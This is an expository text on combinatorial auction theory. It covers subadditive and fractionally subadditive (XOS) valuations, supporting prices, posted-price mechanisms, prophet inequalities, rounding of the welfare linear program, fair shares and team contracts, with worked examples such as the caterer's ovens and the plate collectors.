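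In *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011) use supporting prices as bids. In their setting, each item has its own auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A buyer avoids overbidding if its bids on every set of items add up to no more than the set is worth to it, so it can't lose money whichever items it wins. Supporting prices for S are bids that avoid overbidding and add up to the value of S.

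### Substitutes and hidden complements

A valuation is subadditive if, whenever a bundle is split into parts without dividing any item, the values of the parts add up to at least the value of the bundle. A buyer who wants a left glove only with a right one does not have a subadditive valuation. Lehmann and colleagues call subadditive valuations complement-free, but warn that these valuations can still contain hidden complements.

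For example, suppose a caterer has two possible jobs, each worth 1. The first needs one oven and the second needs two. With one or two ovens the caterer can do one job, and with three ovens both. The values of one, two and three ovens are therefore 1, 1 and 2, which are subadditive and match the taxi costs. But once the caterer owns one oven, the other two are complements, because a second adds nothing while a second and third together add 1.

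The caterer's three ovens have no supporting prices, for the same reason that three taxi riders have no stable ones.

Fractional subadditivity limits hidden complements but doesn't eliminate them. For example, if any one of three items is worth 2, any two together are worth 2, and all three are worth 3, the valuation is fractionally subadditive. But a buyer who already owns one item gains nothing from adding just one more and gains 1 from adding both. Ruling out hidden complements requires submodularity. Lehmann and colleagues cite a result that a valuation is submodular exactly when the values of additional items are subadditive whatever the buyer already owns.

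They also give an example of a submodular valuation, in which a telephone company buys radio licences for overlapping regions and values a bundle at the number of people who live in the area it covers. We can easily find supporting prices by crediting each resident to one of the bundle's licences that cover them, then pricing each licence at the number of residents credited to it. The prices add up to the number of people the bundle covers, and no group of licences is credited with more people than it covers.

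### Lotteries over bundles

We can also split a bundle by chance. Suppose a buyer receives a random set R that contains each item of S with probability at least p. If w is fractionally subadditive, then the expected value satisfies

E[w(R)] ≥ p·w(S).

To prove this, take supporting prices y for S. Whatever set the buyer receives, the part of it that lies in S is worth at least its supporting prices. Taking the average over the lottery gives

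E[w(R)] ≥ E[y(R ∩ S)] = Σ yⱼ·P(j is in R) ≥ p·y(S) = p·w(S),

where the sum runs over the items j in S. Feige proves the result for p = 1/k, where k is a whole number, by using covers instead of prices. If we divide the probability of each set by p, we get a fractional cover of S, and the inequality follows from the definition of fractional subadditivity.

We can also convert any fractional cover of S into a lottery. If the cover has total weight A, we draw one of its sets, choosing each with probability equal to its weight divided by A. Each item of S is then in the drawn set with probability at least 1/A. By the lottery inequality, the expected value of the drawn set is at least w(S)/A, and multiplying by A gives the inequality for the cover. So the lottery condition is another definition of fractional subadditivity.

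A lottery that gives the buyer all of S with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth p·w(S). For a buyer with a fractionally subadditive valuation, this all-or-nothing lottery is therefore the worst way to receive each item in S with probability p. For instance, the plate collector values a 1/2 chance of getting all four plates at 1. A coin toss between the two red plates and the two blue ones also gives each plate with probability 1/2, but is worth 2.

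The same calculation works for shares of time. If a buyer holds one set of items at a time, and holds each item of S for at least a fraction p of the day, the buyer's average value over the day is at least p·w(S).

The caterer may do better with the all-or-nothing lottery. Drawing one of the three pairs of ovens at random gives each oven with probability 2/3, and the caterer always gets two ovens, worth 1. A lottery that gives all three ovens with probability 2/3, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 4/3.

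Feige proves a weaker version for subadditive valuations. If a random set includes each item of S independently with probability 1/k, its expected value is at least w(S)/k. To see why, we paint each item at random in one of k colours. The colour groups together make up S, so by subadditivity their values add up to at least w(S). Each group has the same distribution as the random set, so the random set's expected value is at least w(S)/k.

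The caterer's valuation shows that both conditions matter:

| How the ovens arrive | Chance of each oven | Expected value | p·w(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| A random pair with probability 3/4, otherwise none | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Independently | 2/3 | 34/27 | 36/27 |

In the second row, the ovens do not arrive independently. In the third they do, but 2/3 is not of the form 1/k.

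The difference between the two classes also appears in fair division. *Fair allocations with subadditive and XOS valuations* (Feige and Grinberg, 2025) considers people who are each entitled to some fraction of a collection of goods. It defines a person's maximum expectation share as the highest expected value of any lottery that gives them each item with probability equal to their fraction. It notes that the largest fraction of this share that a random allocation can always give everyone in expectation is 1/2 for subadditive valuations and 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) for fractionally subadditive ones.

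### Single-item bids and the name XOS

A combinatorial auction sells several items together and lets buyers bid on bundles. With 20 items there are more than a million bundles, so buyers need a shorthand for their bids. Nisan compares several such bidding languages. The basic unit is a bid that names a set of items and a price, and buyers can combine these bids in two ways:

- OR means that the buyer will accept any number of the bids, as long as they don't overlap, and pay the sum of their prices.
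- XOR, short for "exclusive or", means that the buyer will accept at most one of the alternatives.

If each bid names a single item, an OR of bids is an additive function. An XOR of several such functions takes whichever gives the highest value. The plate collector can therefore bid:

(red round for 1 OR red square for 1) XOR (blue round for 1 OR blue square for 1).

Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan call valuations of this form XOS, for "XOR of ORs of singletons", where a singleton is a bid on one item. Each OR describes one use for the goods, and the XOR means that the buyer can choose only one. XOS valuations are therefore the maxima of non-negative additive functions, and so the same as the fractionally subadditive valuations. To read supporting prices for a bundle directly from the bid, we find the OR that is worth most for that bundle and use its prices, with zero for any other item.

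Nesting ORs and XORs in more complicated ways wouldn't let buyers express any more valuations with single-item bids. Lehmann and colleagues point out that OR distributes over XOR, as multiplication distributes over addition, so we can rewrite any nested formula as an XOR of ORs. The fractionally subadditive valuations are therefore exactly those that a buyer can express with single-item bids.

However, the bids can be very long. A collector choosing from ten red and ten blue plates needs only 20 single-item bids in XOS form, while Nisan shows that an OR of XORs would need about 2,000. The XOS form is the longer one for a buyer who values each of 20 items at 1 but wants only ten of them. An OR of ten identical XORs, each offering 1 for any single item, uses 200 bids, while the XOS form needs a separate OR for each of the 184,756 sets of ten items. An additive function that is worth 10 on one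 of these sets must assign 1 to each item in it and 0 to the other items, because all 20 together are worth only 10.

The caterer can't express the value of three ovens with single-item bids, but can do so by bidding on a pair:

(ovens 1 and 2 together for 1 OR oven 3 for 1) XOR (oven 1 for 1) XOR (oven 2 for 1).

Bangachev and Weinberg prove a general version of this for the classes between subadditive and fractionally subadditive. The q cities of their cost-sharing game become q packages of items. Suppose a valuation has supporting prices for the packages however we divide a bundle into q of them. Then it is an XOR of ORs in which no bid names more than m/q items, rounded up, where m is the total number of items. To prove this, they divide each bundle into q packages of nearly equal size and bid the supporting price for each whole package. Fractionally subadditive valuations need only bids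 on single items, while subadditive ones may need bids on half of the items.

### Approximating a subadditive valuation

When a valuation w is subadditive but not fractionally subadditive, some bundles have no supporting prices. We can then replace w with ŵ, the largest fractionally subadditive function that never exceeds w, just as we lowered c to ĉ.

With m items, the greedy argument for subsidies gives

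w(S)/H_m ≤ ŵ(S) ≤ w(S)

for every bundle S. Every subadditive valuation on m items therefore lies within a factor H_m of a fractionally subadditive one, as Bhawalkar and Roughgarden prove.

Bangachev and Weinberg improve the factor slightly, to H_{m−1} for m ≥ 2 items. The greedy prices of a part with t items add up to at most H_t times its value, and every part smaller than the whole bundle has at most m − 1 items. If we divide the prices by H_{m−1}, no such part costs more than it is worth. The whole bundle may still cost more than it is worth, but we can then lower the prices until they add up to exactly its value. For two items the factor is 1, so every subadditive valuation on two items is fractionally subadditive. For three items the factor is 3/2 instead of 11/6.

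The approximation also limits how much a subadditive buyer can lose in a lottery. Since w is never below ŵ, which satisfies the lottery inequality,

E[w(R)] ≥ E[ŵ(R)] ≥ p·ŵ(S) ≥ p·w(S)/H_m.

With thirty items, the expected value is therefore at least a quarter of p·w(S).

The same substitution extends results about fractionally subadditive buyers to subadditive ones. In *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* (2026), buyers arrive one at a time, and a seller who has seen only one sample of each buyer's possible valuations must decide immediately what to give them. Suppose a method guarantees a fraction α of the best possible total value when buyers are fractionally subadditive. If buyers are subadditive, the seller can replace every valuation w by ŵ and run the same method. The best allocation is worth at least 1/H_m as much under ŵ as under w, and each buyer's true value for a bundle is at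 least its ŵ value. The method therefore guarantees at least α/H_m of the best possible total value.

This approach always risks losing a logarithmic factor. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) argues that better guarantees for subadditive buyers need proofs that do not go through XOS valuations.

### Where the analogy breaks down

If a coalition has no stable prices, serving it leaves a deficit that somebody has to cover. This problem doesn't arise with a buyer's valuation, because nobody loses money when a bundle has no supporting prices. For example, the caterer still earns 2 with three ovens.

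A second difference is that items can't leave a bundle the way players can leave a coalition. The buyer might break up the bundle, though, and supporting prices can encourage this. The whole bundle costs exactly what it is worth, so the buyer gains nothing from it. A part T costs at most what it is worth, so the buyer's gain, w(T) − y(T), may be positive. For example, if one item is worth 2, two are worth 2 and three are worth 3, the only supporting prices for all three are 1 each. A buyer who can choose freely will then buy one item and gain 1, rather than buy all three and gain nothing.

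The incremental test explains the conflict. Supporting prices for S pass it, so the buyer pays at least as much for any group of items in S as the group adds to the value of the rest. But a buyer will choose all of S only if no group costs more than it adds. Both conditions hold for every group only if w is additive within S. Sellers who use supporting prices to keep a bundle together therefore usually have to charge less than the full amount.

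Supporting prices also differ between buyers, and there may be no single price list that suits everyone. Suppose a second collector wants the same four plates but displays only plates of one shape, and again values each displayed plate at 1. Both collectors have fractionally subadditive valuations, so each has supporting prices for every bundle. Yet no prices clear the market by selling all four plates and giving each collector a bundle they like best at those prices.

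If the first collector gets two plates of the same colour, the second is left with one round plate and one square one, which are worth 1. If the first collector doesn't get a matching pair, their plates are worth at most 1 and the second collector's at most 2, so the total value is never more than 3. Suppose the four prices add up to P. The red pair and the blue pair together cost P, so the cheaper one costs at most P/2, and the first collector can gain at least 2 − P/2 by buying it. The second collector can also gain at least 2 − P/2, by buying the cheaper of the round pair and the square pair. If both get a bundle they like best, their total gain is at least 4 − P. But they pay P for plates worth at most 3, so their total gain is at most 3 − P, which is a contradiction.

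Nisan connects this kind of failure to an integrality gap. If the plates were divisible, each collector could have half of every plate. The first would use half of each same-colour pair and the second half of each same-shape pair, for a total value of 4 instead of 3. In Nisan's model, item prices that separate winning bids from losing ones exist exactly when the linear program for allocating the goods has a whole-number solution. The model also allows prices on "phantom" items, dummy items that enforce a buyer's exclusive choices.

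Lehmann and colleagues describe the gross substitutes property, which is stronger than submodularity. A valuation has this property if raising the price of one item never reduces the buyer's demand for another. Kelso and Crawford proved that market-clearing prices exist if every buyer's valuation has it. The first plate collector's valuation doesn't. If red plates cost 0.4 each and blue plates 0.5 each, the collector buys the red pair. If the price of the red round plate rises to 0.7, the collector switches to the blue pair and no longer wants the red square plate, although its price hasn't changed. Gul and Stacchetti proved that whenever one buyer's valuation lacks the property, we can add other buyers whose valuations have it and obtain a market with no clearing prices.

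## Using supporting prices to sell and allocate goods

No item prices clear the market for the two plate collectors. A seller who only wants the goods to produce a large total value can accept a weaker condition than market clearing and use supporting prices to decide what to charge.

### Selling at half the supporting price

Suppose a seller knows every buyer's valuation and posts one price for each item. The buyers arrive one at a time, in an order the seller can't control. Each buys the bundle of unsold items that gives the largest gain, which is the bundle's value minus its price.

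To set the prices, the seller finds an allocation that maximizes the buyers' total value. Let Oᵢ be the bundle that buyer i gets in this allocation, and let OPT be the total value. We can assume that every item is allocated, because an extra item never lowers a bundle's value. If the valuations are fractionally subadditive, each Oᵢ has supporting prices. Each item j is in exactly one of these bundles, so it has one supporting price aⱼ, and these prices add up to OPT. The seller posts the price pⱼ = aⱼ/2 for each item j.

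Whatever the order of arrival, the buyers end up with goods worth at least OPT/2 in total. To prove this, we split the total value into the money the buyers pay and the gains they keep. Each item that sells brings in aⱼ/2. For the gains, let T be the part of Oᵢ that is still unsold when buyer i arrives. The buyer could buy T, which is worth at least a(T) and costs a(T)/2, so the buyer gains at least a(T)/2. T includes every item of Oᵢ that never sells. The buyers' gains therefore add up to at least half the total of aⱼ over the items that never sell. Adding the money and the gains counts every item once, so

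total value ≥ ½ Σ aⱼ = OPT/2.

For example, a baker and a florist want to rent market stalls A, B and C. The baker can use A and B as a shop, worth 4 per stall, or C as a stand, worth 5, but not both. The florist needs only one stall.

| Stalls | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the baker | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Worth to the florist | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
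| Posted price | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The best allocation gives A and B to the baker and C to the florist, for a total value of 12. The supporting price is 4 for each stall, so the seller posts a price of 2 per stall. If the baker arrives first, both rent their bundles in the best allocation. If the florist arrives first, the florist rents A, gaining 3, and the baker then rents C, also gaining 3. Stall B stays empty and the total value is 10. The proof guarantees a total value of only 6 in this case, made up of 4 in rent and the gain of 2 that the baker could have had from B.

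The argument needs supporting prices only to show that whatever is left of Oᵢ is worth at least a(T). This claim fails for the caterer's three ovens, which have no supporting prices, and with more items it can fail by a wide margin. If we treat the covering game on 20-bit strings as a valuation, all 1,048,575 items together are worth 20, but other buyers can take just under half of them and leave a bundle worth only 1.

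If each item is priced at a fraction t of its supporting price aⱼ, it contributes t·aⱼ if it sells and (1 − t)·aⱼ if it doesn't. The proof's guarantee is therefore the smaller of t and 1 − t, which is largest at t = 1/2.

*Posted Prices with Incomplete Information* (Kesselheim, 2021) gives an example in which half prices work better than prices that clear the market. Two buyers want one item each. The first values A at 1 and B at 100, and the second values B at 100 and C at 1. Prices of 0, 99 and 0 for A, B and C clear the market, but each buyer gains 1 from either item they value. If they buy A and C, the total value is 2 instead of 101. Under the half-price rule, B costs 50 and A and C cost at most 1/2 each. Whoever comes first buys B and the other buyer takes A or C, for a total value of 101.

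### Buyers the seller has not met

Usually the seller knows only how likely each valuation is. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier (2014), in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices*, proved that posted prices can still achieve half the best expected total if the buyers' valuations are independent and fractionally subadditive. To set these prices, we find the best allocation and its supporting prices for each possible set of valuations, then price each item at half its average supporting price.

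A buyer can no longer plan to buy their bundle in the best allocation, because that bundle depends on valuations the buyer hasn't seen. In the proof, each buyer imagines a fresh draw of everyone else's valuations and considers the bundle they would get in the best allocation for that draw. Whether an item is still unsold when a buyer arrives depends only on the earlier buyers, who are independent of this buyer's valuation and of the imagined draw. We can therefore multiply the chance that item j is unsold by the average gain it offers. Summed over buyers, the expected gains from j are at least pⱼ times the chance that j never sells, and the expected revenue from j is pⱼ times the chance that it does. The total over all items is at least Σ pⱼ, which is half the expected optimum. This bound holds even if an adversary picks each arrival after watching the earlier purchases.

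In *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues turn this into a general method. They find prices that work when the valuations are known, then average them and rescale if necessary.

No rule can guarantee more than half, even with one item. Suppose the first buyer values the item at 1, and the second values it at 100 with probability 1/100 and at nothing otherwise. Someone who could see both values would get 1.99 on average. A seller who must decide before the second buyer arrives gets 1 on average, whether they sell to the first buyer or wait for the second.

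With a single kind of item, fixed prices get close to the optimum as the number of copies grows. But *How Many Prices Suffice* (2026) proves that with several kinds, the worst case for fixed item prices is exactly 1/2 of the optimum, however many copies there are. When each buyer wants one item and there are many copies, charging two prices for different copies of an item, chosen partly at random, raises the guarantee to almost 9/13, or 69 per cent.

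The seller doesn't need exact averages, because the half-price proof tolerates errors. An exercise in Georgia Tech's *Homework 4* (2022) asks students to show that if the posted prices lie between δ times and half the supporting prices, the sale still achieves a fraction δ of the optimum. Rare, very high values can dominate averages, so Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, instead learn randomised prices at which each item sells about half the time. They come as close to the 1/2 guarantee as the seller likes, and for a fixed accuracy, the number of past samples they need grows only with log log m, where m is the number of items. When buyers arrive in random order and the seller has no information about their valuations, Rubinstein and Singla still secure a fraction of the optimum proportional to 1/log log m.

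### A linear program for dividing goods

Posted prices have to cope with buyers who come and go. If all the buyers are present, we can try to compute a good allocation directly. Let x(i, S) be the fraction of bundle S that buyer i gets. The welfare linear program is

- maximise Σ x(i, S) wᵢ(S),
- subject to the fractions of bundles containing item j adding up to at most 1, for every item j,
- the fractions that buyer i gets adding up to at most 1, for every buyer i,
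- and x(i, S) ≥ 0.

Solutions in whole numbers are ordinary allocations. The plate collectors' fractional optimum is 4 and their best allocation is worth 3.

Twenty items already give each buyer more than a million variables. The dual program is smaller in one direction, with a price pⱼ for each item and a gain uᵢ for each buyer:

- minimise Σ pⱼ + Σ uᵢ,
- subject to uᵢ ≥ wᵢ(S) − p(S) for every buyer i and bundle S,
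- and pⱼ, uᵢ ≥ 0.

To check all of buyer i's constraints, we need only check the bundle with the largest gain at prices p. We find it with a demand query, in which we ask the buyer which bundle they would buy at these prices. This solves the separation problem, as the search for an overcharged coalition did for cost sharing, so we can solve the whole program efficiently.

Asking what particular bundles are worth may not be enough. In an example from Feige, there are m items, a hidden set T contains √m of them, and a bundle S is worth the larger of |S|/√m + m^(1/3) and the number of items it shares with T. With a million items, T is worth 1,000, while a typical bundle of the same size is worth 101. Almost every bundle we could ask about has too few members of T to affect its value, so we learn nothing about T from the answers. A single demand query at a price of 1/2 per item finds T, because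 T gives a gain of 500 and no other bundle gives as much.

### From fractions to an allocation

Feige turns a fractional solution into an allocation by treating the fractions as probabilities. Each buyer i draws a tentative bundle, choosing S with probability x(i, S). The expected total value of these bundles equals that of the fractional solution, but several buyers may draw the same item.

The simplest remedy is to give each disputed item to one of its claimants at random. On average, at most one rival claims an item, so a buyer keeps each item in their tentative bundle with probability at least 1/2. By the lottery inequality, a buyer with a fractionally subadditive valuation keeps at least half the bundle's value on average.

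A weighted draw raises this to 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent. Suppose N buyers each hold 1/N of an item, so each claims it with probability 1/N. The chance that none of them claims it is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is less than 1/e, so somebody gets it with probability above 1 − 1/e. By symmetry, each buyer gets it with probability at least (1 − 1/e)/N. A buyer who claims the item therefore gets it with probability at least 1 − 1/e. If the fractions are unequal, Feige gives each buyer tokens in proportion to their fraction and treats each token as a small buyer.

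For n buyers, the guarantee is a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the best allocation's value. For two buyers this is 3/4, exactly what the plate collectors achieve. The fraction falls toward 1 − 1/e as n grows, and Feige notes that guaranteeing any larger constant fraction for fractionally subadditive buyers is NP-hard.

Subadditive buyers need a different way of settling disputes over items. In the caterer example, a buyer who keeps each item with probability 1/2 can still lose more than half the value if the wrong items disappear together. Feige constructs cases in which settling each item separately loses a factor that grows without limit, and gives a rounding method that guarantees a factor of 1/2.

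MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations*, reach the same fraction, up to an arbitrarily small loss, with a method that is easier to follow. Each buyer scores the items in their tentative bundle, and each item goes to the buyer who gives it the highest score. A buyer with tentative bundle A imagines a fresh draw of the rivals' bundles and scores, and scores each item in A one point above the best imagined rival score. Let R₁ be the items in A whose best imagined rival score is at least the best real one, and R₂ the items whose best real rival score is at least the best imagined one. The buyer wins everything in R₁ because their score for each of those items is higher than any real rival's. Every item in A is in R₁ or R₂, so w(R₁) + w(R₂) ≥ w(A) by subadditivity. The real and imagined scores come from the same distribution,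 so R₁ and R₂ have the same average value, which is at least w(A)/2.

All the buyers have to do this at once, so their scores depend on one another. MacRury and colleagues resolve this circular dependence by computing the scores from repeated imagined draws. The chains of draws end because the program allocates at most one unit of each item.

### Why subadditive buyers can lose half

Feige's example uses a complete graph on 2n points, in which a line joins every pair. The lines are the items, and there are n buyers. A bundle is worth 2 to any buyer if it contains every line that meets a particular point, and any other non-empty bundle is worth 1. This valuation is subadditive because no bundle is worth more than 2, and the separate values of any two non-empty bundles add up to at least 2.

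Any two points share a line, so only one buyer can get all the lines at a point. The best allocation is therefore worth n + 1. In the fractional solution, each buyer gets 1/(2n) of the full set of lines at each of the 2n points. These fractions add up to 1 for each buyer. Each line belongs to two such sets, so the n buyers together use n × 2 × 1/(2n) = 1 unit of it. Every buyer gets a value of 2, for a total of 2n. The ratio is

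(n + 1)/(2n) = 1/2 + 1/(2n).

With 50 buyers, the best allocation is worth 51 and the fractional one is worth 100, so no rounding method can guarantee a constant fraction above 1/2 of the program's value.

When n = 2, each point has three lines, and the buyers value them just as the caterer values ovens. In general, the 2n − 1 lines at a point are worth 2 together, and any smaller nonempty set of them is worth 1. If the valuations were fractionally subadditive, the full set could be worth at most (2n − 1)/(2n − 2). For large n this is barely above 1, so the example would show almost nothing.

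A method that doesn't use the linear program wouldn't help either. On a general graph, the number of buyers who can each get a value of 2 is limited by the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. It is NP-hard to tell graphs with a large set of this kind from graphs where every such set is far smaller. Feige uses this to show that it is also NP-hard to guarantee any constant fraction above 1/2 of the best allocation's value.

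### Posted prices for subadditive buyers

When exact supporting prices don't exist, the seller can use the supporting prices of the fractionally subadditive approximation ŵ. The buyers still choose by their true valuations, which are never below ŵ, so the half-price proof still works. The supporting prices add up to at least OPT/H_m, so the sale achieves at least OPT/(2H_m). With thirty items, this bound is about an eighth of the optimum.

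*Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) uses demand queries to find prices of this kind. Each query offers the buyer the items of a bundle S at the same price t, and t varies across queries. Suppose the buyer chooses D. Dropping a part T of D would save t|T|, so T must add at least that much to the value of the rest. By subadditivity, T alone is then worth at least t|T|. Charging t for each item in D and zero for the rest of S therefore never prices a part of S above its value. For some value of t, these prices recover w(S) to within a logarithmic factor. The caterer buys all three ovens at any price just below 1/2 each, which recovers almost the maximum of 3/2.

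*An O(log log m) Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (Dütting, Kesselheim and Lucier, 2020) reduced the loss from log m to log log m while keeping a single fixed price for each item. In 2023 Correa and Cristi proved that some rule for buyers who arrive one by one achieves 1/6 of the expected optimum. Their rule uses random scores and thresholds instead of item prices, and their proof doesn't show how to compute the scores. MacRury and colleagues gave an efficient version in October 2026. Kroll and colleagues have since raised the guarantee to just under 1/4.

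The best possible fraction is below 1/2. Cristi and Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Competitive Ratio for Subadditive Online Combinatorial Auctions*, construct a case with four buyers and 2,593 items. The first three buyers can together earn 1 from every item if they follow a common plan, but the plan becomes clear only when the third arrives. If their choices don't match, either an item is wasted or the leftover items are worth one unit less on average to the fourth buyer. This case puts the limit only about 0.000014 below 1/2, but a larger construction lowers it to about 0.444.

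With three buyers, the seller can always secure half. The seller picks one of the first two at random and skips the other. Let f(R) be the average value that the third buyer places on a bundle R, and M the set of all items. The chosen buyer gets the bundle B that maximises wᵢ(B) + f(M∖B), and the third gets the rest. Let S and T be the best division of the goods between the first two buyers alone. Comparing B with S or T, depending on who was chosen, shows that twice the expected total is at least

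w₁(S) + f(T) + w₂(T) + f(S) ≥ w₁(S) + w₂(T) + f(M).

The inequality holds because f is subadditive. The right side is at least the expected optimum, because the first two buyers can't get more than w₁(S) + w₂(T), and the third can't get more than f(M) on average.

| Guaranteed fraction | Fractionally subadditive | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|
| All buyers present, compared with the fractional optimum | 1 − 1/e | 1/2 |
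| Buyers arrive one by one, any rule | 1/2 | At least 1/4, at most 0.444 |
| Buyers arrive one by one, fixed item prices | 1/2 | At least of the order of 1/log log m |

*Learning Anonymous Pricing for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) and MacRury and colleagues both note that it is still open whether fixed item prices can guarantee subadditive buyers a constant fraction. *Generalized Prophet Inequalities for Online Auctions* (2026) achieves this guarantee with more flexible prices, which are set for whole bundles, differ between buyers and change as goods sell.

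Sellers with a single past sample of each buyer's valuation faced a similar gap. *Single-Sample Prophet Inequalities* guarantees about 0.096 of the optimum for fractionally subadditive buyers, but for subadditive buyers the guarantee is weaker by a further factor of H_m, which grows with the number of items m. In November 2026, *A Constant-Factor Single-Sample Prophet Inequality for Subadditive Valuations* removed this dependence on m.

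### Fair shares

An allocation with a large total value can leave some people with very little. Feige's rounding methods help here too, because their guarantees apply to each buyer separately and the methods don't use the valuations. In the setting of Feige and Grinberg, each person is entitled to a fraction of the goods, and the fractions add up to 1. The lotteries that define each person's maximum expectation share together form a feasible solution to the welfare program, and rounding it gives each person the guaranteed 1 − 1/e or 1/2 of that share on average.

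A guarantee that holds on average can still leave someone with a bad bundle, so Feige and Grinberg also study guarantees that hold for the final allocation. They measure these against the anyprice share, which is the largest value v for which some lottery gives a person each item with probability equal to the fraction they are entitled to and never gives them a bundle worth less than v. A plate collector entitled to half the plates has a share of 2, because a coin toss between the two matching pairs always gives a bundle worth 2. For the collector of colours and the collector of shapes, every allocation has a total value of at most 3, so one of them gets at most 1, half of their share.

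For fractionally subadditive valuations, Feige and Grinberg prove that some allocation gives everyone at least 1/6 of their anyprice share, or 4/17 if all have equal entitlements. For subadditive valuations, they guarantee 1/k, where m is the number of items and k is the smallest whole number with m ≤ (k − 1)ᵏ⁻¹. This is 1/6 for 3,000 items and 1/10 for 300 million, so the difference between the two classes hardly matters in practice. There may be no difference in what can be guaranteed, since Feige and Grinberg know of no example that rules out half the anyprice share for subadditive valuations.

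Another approach maximises the product of people's values instead of the sum, so a value close to zero for any one person greatly lowers the result. Dobzinski, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Constant-Factor Approximation for Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, use Feige's rounding repeatedly, each time satisfying some of the people and keeping enough goods for the others. Their method guarantees a constant fraction of the best possible geometric mean of the values, though that fraction is only about 1/375,000.

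### Paying a team

The boundary between the two classes also matters when the "items" are workers. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) considers a principal who hires a team S for a project worth f(S). The principal sees the result but not who worked, so the principal pays each worker a share of the project's value. To make working worthwhile, the share must be at least the worker's cost divided by the value the worker adds to the rest of the team. The shares can't add up to more than 1. Welfare is the project's value minus the workers' costs, and the principal's profit is the value left after paying the shares.

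Aharoni and colleagues prove that the best welfare is at most 188 times the principal's best profit when f is fractionally subadditive, and at most 5 times when f is submodular. Without such a condition, the best profit could be a tiny part of the best welfare, because the most productive team might need nearly all the value as pay. When f is submodular, each remaining worker adds at least as much after the team shrinks, so none needs a larger share. The principal can then cut down a costly team and still keep a good part of its value. A fractionally subadditive f doesn't guarantee that shares won't rise, so the proof uses an algorithm to construct a suitable team.

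For subadditive functions, Aharoni and colleagues show that the ratio can be at least √n − 1 with n workers, so no constant bound is possible. For example, suppose there are 100 workers, each with a cost of 0.01. The first worker produces 1, each further worker up to the 99th adds 0.1, and the 100th adds 1.

| Team size | Project value | Share per worker | Total of shares | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
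| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 10% | 20% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| 11 to 99 | 2 to 10.8 | 10% | Over 100% | Not possible |
| 100 | 11.8 | 1% | 100% | 0 |

The full team produces a welfare of 10.8, but the principal must give away the whole value in shares, and no smaller team earns the principal more than 0.99. The example depends on the last worker's large contribution. Each of the 100 workers adds 1 when the other 99 are present, so a share of 1 per cent is enough for each. Fractional subadditivity rules out such a large contribution, because the average value per worker could not rise when the 100th joins. That worker could then add at most about 0.11, so each worker would need a share of at least 9 per cent, and the principal couldn't afford the full team.
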